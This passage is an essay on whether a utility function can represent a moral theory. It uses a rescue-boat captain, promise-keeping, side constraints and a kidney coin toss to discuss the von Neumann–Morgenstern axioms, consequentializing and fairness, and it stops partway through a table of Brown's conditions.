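# Can a Utility Function Represent a Moral Theory?

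## What it takes for a utility function to represent a moral theory

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome of an act, with higher numbers for outcomes that rank higher. Economists and decision theorists use such functions to describe what people want and to work out what someone with given aims should do when the results of an act are uncertain. Their standard rule for uncertain cases, expected utility theory, is to multiply the utility of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, add up the products, and choose the act with the highest sum. Philosophers have asked whether a utility function can also represent a moral theory, so that choosing the act with the highest sum is always the same as doing what the theory requires. A suitable function is easy to find for classical utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total happiness. Philosophers disagree about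 whether moralities built from rules, rights and duties can be represented this way, partly because they mean different things by "represent".

Consider a moral theory with two clauses: never kill an innocent person, and otherwise save as many lives as you can. Few people hold exactly this view, but it combines an absolute prohibition with a goal that can be met to different degrees, and most of the difficulties arise from that combination. Suppose a rescue boat captain has time for only one trip and can save either five people to the east or two to the west. The theory requires her to go east. If a sandbar closes the eastern channel, she must go west. But she must not run over and kill a swimmer to reach ten people, or even ten thousand.

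A verdict classifies an act as required, permitted or wrong, and the captain's menu is the set of acts open to her on one occasion. Peterson (2008), in *The Asymmetry Argument*, treats a moral theory as something that assigns verdicts to acts. This leaves out explanations, such as why the swimmer matters, but it gives a utility function something definite to match.

### Order and distance

When the captain knows exactly where each act leads, it is easy to write a matching utility function. Give the number n to an outcome in which she saves n people and kills nobody, and give −1 to every outcome in which she kills an innocent person. Going east scores 5, going west 2, staying in harbour 0 and running down the swimmer −1, so the available act with the highest score is the one the theory requires. This works only if "the captain killed someone" counts as part of the outcome. Philosophers call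 this move consequentializing, and Brown (2011) argues in *Consequentialize This* that it fails for several sorts of moral theory. Even with this knowledge, the function doesn't match the theory if every available act kills an innocent person, because all the acts then score −1 and tie for best, whereas the theory's first clause makes them all wrong.

Numbers used this way are ordinal, meaning that only their order matters. If the 5 were 50 and the −1 were −1,000, the captain would steer the same course. The Mohs scale of hardness is also ordinal. Topaz scores 8 and talc 1 because topaz scratches talc, but this doesn't mean topaz is eight times as hard. A ranking has to meet few conditions to be represented by ordinal numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a finite set of options has an ordinal utility function exactly when the ranking is complete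 and transitive. Complete means that any two options can be compared. Transitive means that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.

Two utility functions that rank certain outcomes identically can still disagree about risky choices. Suppose fog hides the channel, and the captain thinks a dash through it is equally likely to save ten people and kill nobody or to kill a swimmer and save no one. Her alternative is to save two people for certain, which has a utility of 2. If killing is assigned −1, the dash has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4.5, so it ranks above the alternative. If killing is assigned −1,000, the dash has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −495, so it ranks below.

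The same point applies outside morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates it with an umbrella and a 60% chance of rain. If getting wet scores 0, carrying the umbrella 5 and walking dry without it 10, taking the umbrella has the higher expected score, 5 to 4. If the scores are instead 2, 4 and 8, which keeps the outcomes in the same order, leaving it at home has the higher expected score, 4.4 to 4.

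Expected utility therefore needs cardinal numbers, in which the size of the differences matters as well as the order. Peterson holds that anyone who wants to express all moral theories in terms of consequences needs them too, though he notes that Campbell Brown and Douglas Portmore think an ordinal ranking is enough. Risk is not his only reason. Without cardinal numbers, we can't average the results of a type of act, as some rule-based forms of consequentialism require, or tell whether two fairly good acts together achieve more than one very good one. Brown and Portmore would have the stronger case if a moral theory covered only acts with known results, but hardly any real acts are like that.

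### From lotteries to numbers

It is not obvious how to measure the distance between two outcomes, as opposed to their order. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician von Neumann and the economist Morgenstern proposed doing it by asking people to compare lotteries. They likened the state of the subject to the early theory of heat, when people could feel that one body was warmer than another but could not express by how much. In their example, someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. She is offered either a cup of coffee or a glass that holds tea or milk with equal probability. If she prefers the coffee, then coffee is further above milk for her than tea is above coffee, so we can learn about distances from her preferences without asking her for a quantity.

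We can turn this into a number by varying the odds. Suppose a judge considers three outcomes in which nobody kills anyone: the captain saves no one, saves two people, or saves five. We assign a utility of 0 to saving no one and 1 to saving five. We then offer the judge a lottery that saves five with probability p and otherwise saves no one, and adjust p until she finds the lottery exactly as good as saving two for certain. If she does so at p = 3/4, the lottery is worth 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4, so saving two people has a utility of 3/4.

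The end points were arbitrary. If the scale had run from 1 to 5, the lottery would have had a utility of 3/4 × 5 + 1/4 × 1 = 4, and so would saving two. Each new number is four times the old one, plus one. On both scales, saving two lies three quarters of the way from bottom to top, and the judge's answer measures that proportion.

All this assumes that the judge values a lottery at the probability-weighted sum of its prizes. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem replaces that assumption with four conditions, or axioms, on the ranking. In the table, f, g and h are options, either sure outcomes or lotteries. The sign ≻ means "better than", ∼ "equally good" and ≽ "at least as good as". The lottery αf + (1−α)h gives f with probability α and h otherwise. Both α and β lie strictly between 0 and 1.

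| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good | f ≻ g, or g ≻ f, or f ∼ g |
| Transitivity | If f is at least as good as g, and g as h, then f is at least as good as h | If f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h |
| Continuity | If f is better than g and g better than h, some lottery between f and h is better than g and some other is worse | If f ≻ g ≻ h, then for some α and β: αf + (1−α)h ≻ g ≻ βf + (1−β)h |
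| Independence | If f is better than g, mixing each with the same third option in the same proportion keeps that order | If f ≻ g, then for every h and α: αf + (1−α)h ≻ αg + (1−α)h |

The 1944 book arranges its axioms differently and lists no separate independence condition; the versions of continuity and independence here follow Peterson, who reads f ≻ g as "f is morally better than g". If a ranking of lotteries over finitely many outcomes meets all four conditions, there is a function u with these two properties:

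- f ≻ g exactly when u(f) > u(g)
- u(αf + (1−α)g) = αu(f) + (1−α)u(g)

The second line is the expected utility rule. Conversely, any ranking that comes from such a function meets all four conditions, so no such function can represent a theory that breaks even one of them. The function is unique up to scale and zero point, meaning that any other function that represents the ranking this way has the form cu + d, where c is a positive number and d is any number. The minus sign on −1 therefore had no meaning in itself, and it is not meaningful to say that one outcome has "twice the utility" of another, because moving the zero point can change both signs and ratios.

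Each axiom has critics. Completeness requires that any two outcomes be comparable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's decision theory entry raises doubts about whether anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Many critics of completeness think rationality constrains the judgements a person makes but does not require her to make one. Transitivity has a more practical defence. Someone who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C, will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then give up C plus some money to get A back, which leaves her with what she started with but less money.

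Independence, which seems plausible in the abstract, implies that if two rescue plans would fail in the same storm with the same results, the storm should not affect which plan is better. The French economist Maurice Allais found a case where many people disagree, and the encyclopedia gives a version with a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whichever ticket comes up, while the other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 now pay nothing under either option, and many of the same people switch to the gamble on $2,500. Within each choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same under both options, so by independence changing what they pay should not change which option is better. No utility function defined on the sums of money alone can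 reproduce both answers.

Continuity is the axiom that matters most for a rule like "never kill". It implies that a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, could be worth taking for a modest gain. Many people would say that no chance of death is worth ten dollars, but as the same entry points out, they would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped. This reply has some force against people who say they refuse all risk to their own lives, but less against someone who thinks that killing another person differs in kind from losing a bet.

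### What the numbers stand for

The word "utility" is misleading here because the classical utilitarians Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick used it for pleasure or happiness, an idea the theorem does not contain. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had "practically defined numerical utility" as whatever can properly enter into calculations of expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains that, when applied to morals, the existence of a utility function is a mathematical fact about how permissions cohere and brings no further metaphysical commitment. The number assigned to an outcome need not measure the outcome's goodness. It can reflect the strength of the captain's reasons for bringing the outcome about, including reasons that depend on her being the one who would do the killing.

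Even when a theory comes with its own measure of how good outcomes are, utility need not be proportional to it. The judge found saving two lives for certain equal to a three-quarters chance of saving five, even though the gamble saves 3.75 lives on average. She may think the first two rescues matter more than the next three, or she may think every life counts the same but dislike gambling with lives. Her utility function is the same either way. *Expected utility* (2002) cites Leonard Savage, who extended the theory to cases without known probabilities and warned in 1954 against confusing utility in the von Neumann–Morgenstern sense with the older notion of utility in riskless situations. The economist Kenneth Arrow went further and called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept".

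The wording of the two-clause theory does not determine a utility function. "Save as many lives as you can" implies that saving five lives is better than saving two, and any function that rises with the number saved respects that. But the clause leaves open whether saving two for certain is better than a three-quarters chance of saving five. Whoever writes down the function has to decide this, and the decision adds something to the theory.

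### What the function has to match

A utility function in ethics may be meant to represent either a moral theory or one person's moral judgements, and the two call for different evidence. A theory's verdicts follow from its wording and cover every possible case, so a single case where the function gives a different verdict shows that the representation fails. A person's judgements are finite in number, and she may be tired, misread a question or answer it differently on another day, so a model fitted to her answers can be good and still miss some of them. It counts against the model if it repeatedly errs in the same way on the same kind of case.

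Whether a ranking is complete also depends on whether it records a person's choices or her judgements about what is better. Her choices satisfy completeness automatically, because when she has to choose she chooses something, but she may have no judgement about which option is better. A questionnaire that makes her pick one of two rescues will therefore produce a complete ranking even if her judgements are incomplete. The utilities derived from her preferences also need not be her actual desires, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* acknowledges. It adds that some other formula might match both her preferences and her thinking, though it still treats actual desires as the best explanation of why the utilities fit.

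To represent a moral theory, a utility function must give the theory's verdicts for every menu of acts, including when outcomes are uncertain and in new cases that nobody had in mind when writing the function. Agreement on a few examples is not enough, and the same function must be used throughout. Peterson includes the requirement about menus in his definition of equivalence, which counts two theories as equivalent only if they rank acts alike whichever set of acts one applies them to.

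A theory's verdicts on a single menu of options reveal little about how it ranks them. When the captain can go east, go west or stay in harbour, the theory requires going east and makes the other two wrong. Those verdicts don't show that going west is better than staying in harbour. We can tell that only when the sandbar closes the eastern channel and the theory requires going west.

If we could choose a new utility function for each menu, we could represent any moral theory, but the representation would be useless. For any menu, we could assign 1 to the acts the theory permits and 0 to the rest. Saving two people would then score 0 when the captain could save five and 1 when she could not. These numbers always agree with the theory because they are copied from its verdicts, so they don't help with the next case. A single function can have a milder form of the same fault. With enough adjustable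 parts, it can match any fifty answers a person has already given, so a better test is whether it predicts the fifty-first.

A utility function has to be tested separately on risky acts, because a theory's verdicts about them do not simply follow from its verdicts about acts with certain outcomes. The philosopher Frank Jackson described a physician, Jill, whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. The moral uncertainty entry assigns utilities of 100 to the cure, 90 to relief and −100 to death. Drugs B and C then have an expected utility of 0 each, and drug A has 90. Jill should prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other drugs would turn out better. A function that matched a theory only where the facts are known would not help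 her choose. The two-clause theory is incomplete in the same way, since its wording does not settle whether "never kill" also means "never run a one-in-a-million risk of killing".

### Three senses of discontinuity

Critics of utility functions in ethics sometimes object that a function could represent ordinary morality only if it jumped somewhere. This objection can mean three different things.

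It can mean that the continuity axiom fails. Suppose the captain can save two people for certain, or attempt to save three with some risk of killing a swimmer instead, and suppose that on her view no risk of killing is worth an extra life. The moral uncertainty entry's version of the axiom requires that a wrong act still be wrong when the probabilities change very slightly. But on the captain's view, saving only two is wrong if the attempt carries no risk and required if it carries any risk at all, even one in a trillion.

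No von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function can behave like this. If saving three has a utility of 3, saving two has 2 and killing has −1,000, then attempting to save three has a higher expected utility than saving two whenever the risk of killing is below 1 in 1,003. Making the killing a thousand times worse lowers that limit to about one in a million but does not remove it.

A utility function can jump as some quantity varies without violating the continuity axiom. An amended theory might permit the captain to run down the swimmer once a thousand lives depend on it. Its utility function could assign killing −1,000 when it saves up to 999 people, and the number of people saved when it saves 1,000 or more. Utility then jumps from −1,000 to 1,000 between 999 and 1,000 lives. The ranking of lotteries still meets all four axioms, because the continuity axiom concerns small changes in probability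 and doesn't limit how much utility can differ between one outcome and the next. Since lives come in whole numbers, this is strictly a very large step rather than a break in a curve, but a break could occur with a continuous quantity such as hours of pain or litres of medicine. The size of the step is meaningful only on a cardinal scale, because ordinal utilities can be respaced freely without changing the ranking of outcomes.

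The remaining possibility is that the verdict changes suddenly while utility changes smoothly. Suppose the captain can either save five people for certain or try to save ten, with probability p of success and no danger of killing anyone. If utility equals the number of lives saved, the certain rescue has a utility of 5 and the attempt has an expected utility of 10p. At 49%, the attempt is worth 4.9 and is wrong; at exactly 50%, she may do either; at 51%, it is worth 5.1 and is required. The attempt's expected utility rises linearly by only 0.2 as the verdict changes from wrong to required. Any theory that sorts a continuous range into required, permitted and wrong will change its verdict suddenly somewhere in that range.

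In the model, only a failure of the continuity axiom or a leap in utility counts as a jump. An act's turning from wrong to required when one more life is at stake does not by itself establish either. To find one, we would have to ask about lotteries on both sides of the change, such as how much risk of saving nobody the captain should accept for a chance of saving 1,000 lives instead of 999.

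## Describing outcomes so that rules, agents and fairness count

The captain's utility function gave −1 to every outcome in which she kills an innocent person, so it counts the killing as part of the outcome. On a narrower view, an outcome contains only what the act causes, such as who is alive that evening. Utilitarians tend to take the narrow view, because they care only about happiness, and keeping a promise does not in itself add any. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, philosophers now usually count everything that would be true if the agent performed the act, including the act itself and her motive for it. Brown goes as far as possible in this direction and takes the outcome to be an entire possible world, a complete way things might be.

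This broad notion of an outcome allows any feature of an act that a theory treats as relevant to be counted as a feature of the act's outcome. James Dreier stated this general method in 1993, in a passage that Brown quotes, and Douglas Portmore defended a version of it in 2007. Under this method, a theory that forbids breaking promises becomes a ranking in which a broken promise makes an outcome worse, though the method doesn't specify how much worse. If the prohibition is absolute, Dreier gives it lexical priority, so other considerations count only between outcomes that the prohibition ranks equally.

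Suppose Abe has promised to spend Saturday helping a friend move house. Keeping the promise would produce 10 units of happiness, and so would spending the day with his brother. If only happiness counts, he may do either, but most people think he should keep his promise. We can match that judgment by subtracting 3 units from any outcome that contains a broken promise, so that keeping the promise scores 10 and breaking it scores 7. With the same deduction, Abe should still help his friend if the day with his brother would produce 12 units, because 12 − 3 = 9, but he should break the promise if it would produce 14, because 14 − 3 = 11. A theory that only tells people to keep their promises unless something important is at stake doesn't specify the size of the deduction, so whoever writes the function has to choose it.

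Some writers prefer to attach the rule to the act and leave the outcome alone. Tippit (2014), in *Modeling exogenous moral norms*, describes a proposal of this kind by the philosopher Joseph Heath. Each act a gets a score n(a) for how well it complies with the relevant norms, and this is added to the expected utility of its results:

v(a) = n(a) + Σ p(o|a)u(o)

Here p(o|a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does a, and u(o) is the utility of that outcome. In Heath's example, the norms reverse the order three acts would have if ranked by their results alone.

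| Act | Score for the norms | Expected utility of results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 3.2 | 13.2 |
| Second | 6 | 5.0 | 11.0 |
| Third | 0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Heath's formula is arithmetically equivalent to Dreier's recipe. The probabilities of an act's outcomes sum to one, so adding 10 to the first act's total gives the same result as adding 10 to the utility of each of its possible outcomes. Someone who writes the norm into the outcomes can therefore reach any verdict that follows from Heath's formula. The formula also has the same limitation as Abe's three units. The third act would have the highest total if its results were good enough, so a finite score is better suited to rules that can be outweighed than to absolute ones.

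### Whose violation it is

Abe's function penalizes every broken promise, no matter who breaks it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case where this goes wrong. Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. With everything else equal, the function subtracts three units if he breaks his promise and six if he keeps it, so maximizing it means breaking the promise, which common sense does not require. A larger penalty doesn't help, because two penalties of any size are worse than one.

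Robert Nozick made the same point about rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought that rights are side constraints, which limit what each of us may do in pursuit of any goal, including reducing rights violations. He contrasted this with a "utilitarianism of rights", which aims to minimize the total number of violations and so tells you to kill one innocent person if that is the only way to stop somebody else from killing two. The captain's function already includes a side constraint, since it gives −1 to outcomes in which *she* kills someone. If a rival skipper will run down two swimmers unless the captain runs down one, holding back leaves her score at 0.

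The ranking must therefore be agent-relative, meaning that it depends on who is acting. The encyclopedia supports this not only because it gets the verdict right but also because Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises and no comparable responsibility for making sure that Bert and Carl keep theirs. He therefore has grounds to prefer the outcome in which he keeps his word, while a bystander who cares about promises would prefer the outcome with fewer broken ones.

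Brown thinks this takes us outside consequentialism, which he defines as the view that an act is right exactly when it maximizes a single thing, the good. His argument uses two possible worlds. In the first, Bert violates a right and Abe violates none, and in the second, Abe violates a right and Bert violates none. For each man, we can score each world by counting the violations he commits in it.

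| World | Violations by Abe | Violations by Bert | Utility for Abe | Utility for Bert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

A theory of side constraints requires Abe to choose the first of these worlds if he has to choose between them, and Bert to choose the second if he does. A shared ranking would put the same world on top whoever was choosing, so it can't represent both requirements.

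Abe and Bert may still be maximizing the same thing, just as two runners in a race both aim to win. Brown tries to make this precise by ranking pairs of worlds and people. The first world paired with Abe ranks above the second world paired with Abe, because Abe violates fewer rights in the first. The order is reversed for Bert. A single ranking of pairs can then give the verdicts for each person.

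The trouble is that too many rankings of pairs can do so. When Abe chooses, he compares only pairs that contain Abe, and Bert compares only pairs that contain Bert. No choice ever depends on how one of Abe's pairs ranks against one of Bert's. We could put all of Abe's pairs above all of Bert's, or all of them below, and every verdict would stay the same. Brown concludes that there is no single good here to maximize. There are many things that ought to be maximized, a different one for each person. (Agent neutrality is one of three conditions that, as he proves, together amount to his definition of consequentialism.)

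This is a good argument about the word "consequentialism", but a much weaker objection to representing a moral theory by utilities. Decision theory has never needed one ranking that everybody shares. A von Neumann–Morgenstern function represents one ranking at a time, and because its scale and zero point are arbitrary, it gives no basis for comparing one person's utilities with another's. Brown finds the same kind of freedom in the ranking of pairs. The theory of side constraints needs one function for each agent, and a single formula gives them all: an agent's utility for a world is minus the number of rights that she herself violates in it. *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (Hammond 1992) defends expected utility as a standard for ethics and still allows the evaluation of consequences to depend on who evaluates them.

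A drawback of agent-relative functions is that they do not state a common goal for society. Utilitarians can ask which outcome is best and tell everyone to help bring it about. A theory of side constraints may instead put people in conflict, as it does with Abe and Bert, each of whom must choose the world that the other must reject. If the aim is only to reproduce what the theory requires of each person, the function should reproduce that conflict too.

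Brown also acknowledges, but doesn't pursue, a way to keep a single ranking. His model lets any agent choose between any worlds, even worlds in which that agent never existed. If we allowed only choices that people could really face, there might be no world available to two different agents. The world in which Abe chose to keep his hands clean differs slightly from the world in which Bert chose to dirty his own. One ranking could then order the worlds open to Abe as suits Abe, and those open to Bert as suits Bert, without contradiction. But this works only because the worlds are described so finely that no two people ever face the same outcome.

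### Lies told now and lies told later

The same problem arises within one person's life. Suppose a theory forbids lying absolutely, and a woman expects to tell two lies later this week unless she tells one today. If her function penalizes all her own lies equally, it ranks lying today above not lying today, which the theory does not permit. It seems that her function should penalize the lie she could tell now, and that tomorrow she will need another function that penalizes the lie she could tell then.

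A commenter raises this objection in the LessWrong discussion *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function*, which starts from Peterson's work. The commenter argues that a phrase like "lying now" makes what is really a new ranking of consequences at almost every moment look like a single function. On this view, no stable function over the history of the world can represent a prohibition on lying.

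Another commenter replies that a single function over whole histories is enough. It assigns a utility of negative infinity to any history in which the agent lies, and ordinary values to the rest. The woman gains nothing by lying today to avoid lying later, because a history with one lie is already as bad as a history with two. As long as some course of action contains no lies, the highest-ranked one will contain none, and the function never has to change. Infinite utilities do cause other problems when outcomes are uncertain.

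Now suppose that every option contains a lie, most simply because she lied yesterday. Every history still open to her includes that lie, so they all have the same infinitely bad value, and the function permits her to lie every day for the rest of her life. The same problem arises in the case we began with. If she really will lie later unless she lies today, both options lead to histories with lies in them, so the function ranks them equally, but the prohibition does not. According to the reply, behaviour becomes "totally arbitrary" when no option is free of the risk of a lie, and it should. But someone who lied yesterday is still not supposed to lie today, and since hardly anyone can be certain of never lying again, the function would almost never distinguish between options.

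A better function over histories is available, at least for choices with known results. Suppose for simplicity that she tells at most one lie a day. Let a lie on Monday subtract 1/3 from a history's value, a lie on Tuesday 1/9, a lie on Wednesday 1/27, and so on, dividing by three each day. Lying every day from Tuesday onwards, for ever, would subtract 1/9 + 1/27 + 1/81 + … = 1/6, which is less than Monday's lie subtracts alone. So on Monday the function ranks lying below not lying, even if the lie would prevent any number of later lies. On Tuesday it does the same for Tuesday's lie, whatever she said on Monday, because what she said is part of every history she can still choose. One unchanging function therefore gives the prohibition's verdicts every day, even for people who have lied before.

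Some theories that forbid lying cannot be represented by a single utility function that depends only on the days on which the agent lies. Suppose that on Sunday she must accept one of two invitations. The first will lead her to lie on Monday, and the second will lead her to lie on Tuesday and Wednesday. Neither requires a lie on Sunday. If the theory also asks her to keep her future lies few, it tells her to accept the first invitation, so it ranks lying on Monday above lying on Tuesday and Wednesday. But if on Monday she must choose between lying then and lying on the next two days, the prohibition reverses that ranking. To represent both rankings, we must either let the function change from Sunday to Monday or describe the histories more fully, for example by recording which lies she was in a position to refuse when she made her choice.

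### A fair chance

The features we have added so far are things that somebody did. Fairness is harder to describe, because it can depend on something that might have happened and didn't. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, raised this difficulty against the economist John Harsanyi, who had argued for utilitarianism from the theory of rational choice under uncertainty. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, explain it with a donated kidney. Two patients, Ann and Bob, need the kidney equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think the hospital should toss a coin instead of simply giving the kidney to one of them.

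| Option | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss for it | Ann gets the kidney | Bob gets the kidney |
| Give it to Ann | Ann gets the kidney | Ann gets the kidney |
| Give it to Bob | Bob gets the kidney | Bob gets the kidney |

If the only outcomes are "Ann gets the kidney" and "Bob gets the kidney", a fair coin toss between them can't have a higher expected utility than both, whatever the utility function. The toss's expected utility is the average of the two outcomes' utilities, and an average of two numbers can't be higher than both.

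Preferring the toss to both gifts violates the independence axiom. The toss and the gift to Ann have the same result if the coin lands heads, so by independence the choice between them should depend only on tails. If the toss is better, it must be better for Bob to get the kidney than for Ann to get it. But the toss and the gift to Bob have the same result on tails, so if the toss is better than that gift too, it must be better for Ann to get the kidney than for Bob. The economist Paul Samuelson defended independence by pointing out that if heads comes up, tails does not, so what would have happened on tails shouldn't affect how we judge what happens on heads. People who favour the toss think it can, because if Bob loses, it matters to them that he would have got the kidney on tails.

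Loosening the treatment of risk doesn't necessarily help. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory lets people give extra weight to the worse results of a gamble, and it can accommodate the choices in Allais's lotteries. But Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, point out that on her theory, too, a lottery is never worth more than its best prize, whereas the coin toss has to be worth more than either of its outcomes.

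John Broome replied in 1991 that the outcomes are badly described. If the toss is better because it is fair, then "Bob gets the kidney after a fair toss" and "Bob gets the kidney outright" are different outcomes, just as getting money honestly differs from getting it dishonestly. If giving the kidney to either patient is worth 1 and a fair procedure adds 0.1, the toss is worth 1.1 however the coin lands, and giving the kidney outright is worth 1. Preferring the toss then no longer violates independence, because the toss and the outright gifts have no outcomes in common.

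The description of an outcome also has to cover the past. Suppose the hospital tosses the coin and Ann wins. The doctors could now give her the kidney or toss again, and if tossing were always better than giving it outright, they would never finish. If the description includes the first toss, Ann has already won by a fair procedure and a second toss adds nothing. Philosophers have long argued about whether people who reject independence can stick to their plans, mostly in connection with attitudes to risk. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson extend the argument to preferences for fairness. Hammond's approach can readily include the first toss, since he treats a consequence as a whole history and would include even an earlier resolution if it mattered ethically.

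However, this repair is worryingly easy. If we may split an outcome in two whenever somebody seems to violate an axiom, nobody can ever violate one. For example, the same repair would make it consistent to take the sure $2,400 in Allais's first choice and the gamble in his second. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is likely to bring regret, so we could call it a worse outcome than merely winning nothing.

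Broome therefore limited splitting by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Differences in fairness meet this test, because it is reasonable to care about how a patient came to lose. But suppose a doctor prefers a toss to a gift only when the coin is silver. Nobody has a reason to prefer one result to another because of the coin's metal, so we may not include the metal in the outcomes, and the doctor's preferences do violate independence. Regret is a harder case because people disagree about whether it is reasonable to let it guide a choice.

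The limit restores some force to the axioms, but it has to come from outside them, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't settle which differences give a person reason to prefer one outcome to another. A moral theory can often settle this itself, for example by counting fairness as relevant and silver as irrelevant. But when we fit a function to one person's judgements, we would have to decide which of her concerns are reasonable before we could find her inconsistent.

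Broome's way of describing outcomes also raises a technical difficulty, because the theorem assumes that the judge can rank every lottery over the outcomes, including those that give one outcome for certain. One such option is that Ann is certain to get the kidney by winning a fair toss. This option is impossible, because if she is certain to get the kidney, the toss isn't fair. Hammond likewise wants an ethical theory to cover every logically possible arrangement of choices and chances over its consequences, even purely hypothetical ones. Broome's descriptions therefore require the judge to rank more options, including some that contradict themselves. Bradley and Stefánsson also doubt, in their 2023 article, whether every redescription can avoid contradiction.

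In the 2015 article, Bradley and Stefánsson avoid the problem by giving up independence, the requirement that results on heads and results on tails contribute separately to the value of an option. They build on a decision theory by Richard Jeffrey, who assigned desirability to every proposition except the impossible one, and they add propositions about what would have happened. A world where the coin lands heads and Bob gets the kidney, but Ann would have got it on tails, can then be better than a world where Bob gets it and would have got it either way. The desirability of a coin toss is still the probability-weighted average of the desirabilities of the ways it could turn out, so the theory keeps a function and a rule for averaging. In *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism*, Stefánsson (2015) calls the view that the value of what happens often depends on what could have happened "modal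 consequentialism".

Their later article suggests more specifically that a chance of getting something is itself good for the person who has it, and that the first part of a chance is worth more than the last. If half a chance of the kidney is worth 0.6 to each patient and a certainty is worth 1, then tossing a coin does a total of 1.2 units of good, while giving the kidney to one patient outright does only 1. This agrees with Broome's repair about Ann and Bob, but the two can disagree about other people. A fixed bonus for fair procedures favours an even coin, but if chances are goods and people differ in how much each further bit of chance is worth to them, a weighted coin might do more good. So two descriptions that both save Diamond's verdict can be tested against each other on new cases.

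### When every verdict fits

If there is no limit on what goes into an outcome, we can include the whole menu. "The captain saved two people when she could have saved five" and "the captain saved two people when two was the most she could save" are then different outcomes. A function that had to be rewritten for each menu was useless because it merely copied the theory's verdicts, but these fuller descriptions let us turn it into a single function that works for every menu. It assigns 1 to each outcome of an act that the theory permits and 0 to each outcome of an act that the theory forbids.

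This approach also works for risky acts. If the description of an outcome includes the risks the captain ran, every possible result of a permitted act gets 1, so the act's expected utility is 1. The function can then match her refusal to run a one-in-a-trillion risk of killing a swimmer, which no function over ordinary outcomes could do. It can represent any consistent set of verdicts, provided each menu has at least one permitted act. If a menu has none, all its acts tie.

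A commenter in the LessWrong thread calls a function like this "as true as it is irrelevant". The function is copied from the theory's verdicts, so it can't supply a verdict on a new case. Redescription can also turn consequentialist theories into rules. Another commenter observes that any theory about acts becomes a set of rules if we list what each person must do at each time, and a third turns a utility function into a rule against lying except when a lie would maximize utility. The thread begins with Peterson's claim that consequentialists can account for rights and duties, while theories of rights and duties can't account for the importance of consequences. Unrestricted redescription is poor support for that asymmetry, because both sides can use it.

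Hammond accepts much of this. The economist Amartya Sen had argued that even if we widen the definition of a consequence to include actions and violated rights, judging by consequences can still differ from judging by duties that take account of consequences. Hammond answers that we can always remove the difference by widening the definition further. He admits that this makes consequentialism a tautology that has meaning only once someone specifies which consequences count. He would rather people argued about which ones count than about the general doctrine.

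Hammond's theory shows that a utility function makes substantive moral claims once the list of features that describe an outcome is fixed. He describes a social outcome by what happens to each individual, and he assumes that only each individual's own probabilities matter. Suppose one coin toss saves both Ann and Bob on heads and neither on tails, while another saves Ann on heads and Bob on tails. Each of them has a half chance of survival either way, so on Hammond's assumptions the two tosses are equally good. Many people would disagree, either because they want to be sure that somebody survives or because they think it fairer for the two to share a fate. They could make the theory rank the tosses differently by adding "survived alone" to the description of what happens to Ann, but they would then be changing the list after seeing the result.

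Settling the list of features in advance also makes it possible for Abe's function to fail to fit a theory. Suppose we record only how much happiness an outcome contains and how many promises Abe himself has broken in it, and suppose that more happiness is never worse. Then a theory doesn't fit if it requires him to break a promise for four extra units of happiness but to keep the same promise when breaking it would produce five. We could add a feature to explain the difference, such as whether his friend would be left stranded, but we would then have to count it in every other case where a friend is left stranded.

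The description of an outcome should never include the theory's own verdicts, such as "Abe acted wrongly", because nobody can tell whether they apply without consulting the theory first. It can include "Abe broke a promise", since we can find out whether he did so without knowing whether it was wrong. It is less clear whether to include the acts that were available but not chosen. Including all of them lets a utility function represent every theory, but someone who believes that saving two people is worse when she could have saved five can legitimately count the option of saving five among the things that matter to her.

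## One ranking for every choice: dilemmas, optional sacrifice and changing menus

If we describe outcomes without mentioning the unchosen acts, saving two people is the same outcome whether or not the captain could have saved five, so it has the same utility on every menu. One set of utilities then has to give the right verdicts on all menus. For some moral theories, this is impossible even when every act has a known result, and Brown has worked out which ones.

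In Brown's model, a menu is any finite, non-empty set of possible worlds from which an agent must choose one. A moral theory is a function R that gives, for each agent i and menu A, the set Rᵢ(A) of worlds the theory permits. R maximizes a ranking if, on every menu, it permits exactly the worlds that rank at least as high as every other world on that menu. Brown proves that R maximizes exactly one complete ranking if and only if R meets three conditions.

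| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Neutrality | Two agents who face the same menu may choose the same things | Rᵢ(A) = Rⱼ(A) |
| No Moral Dilemmas | Every menu has at least one permitted option | Rᵢ(A) ≠ ∅ |
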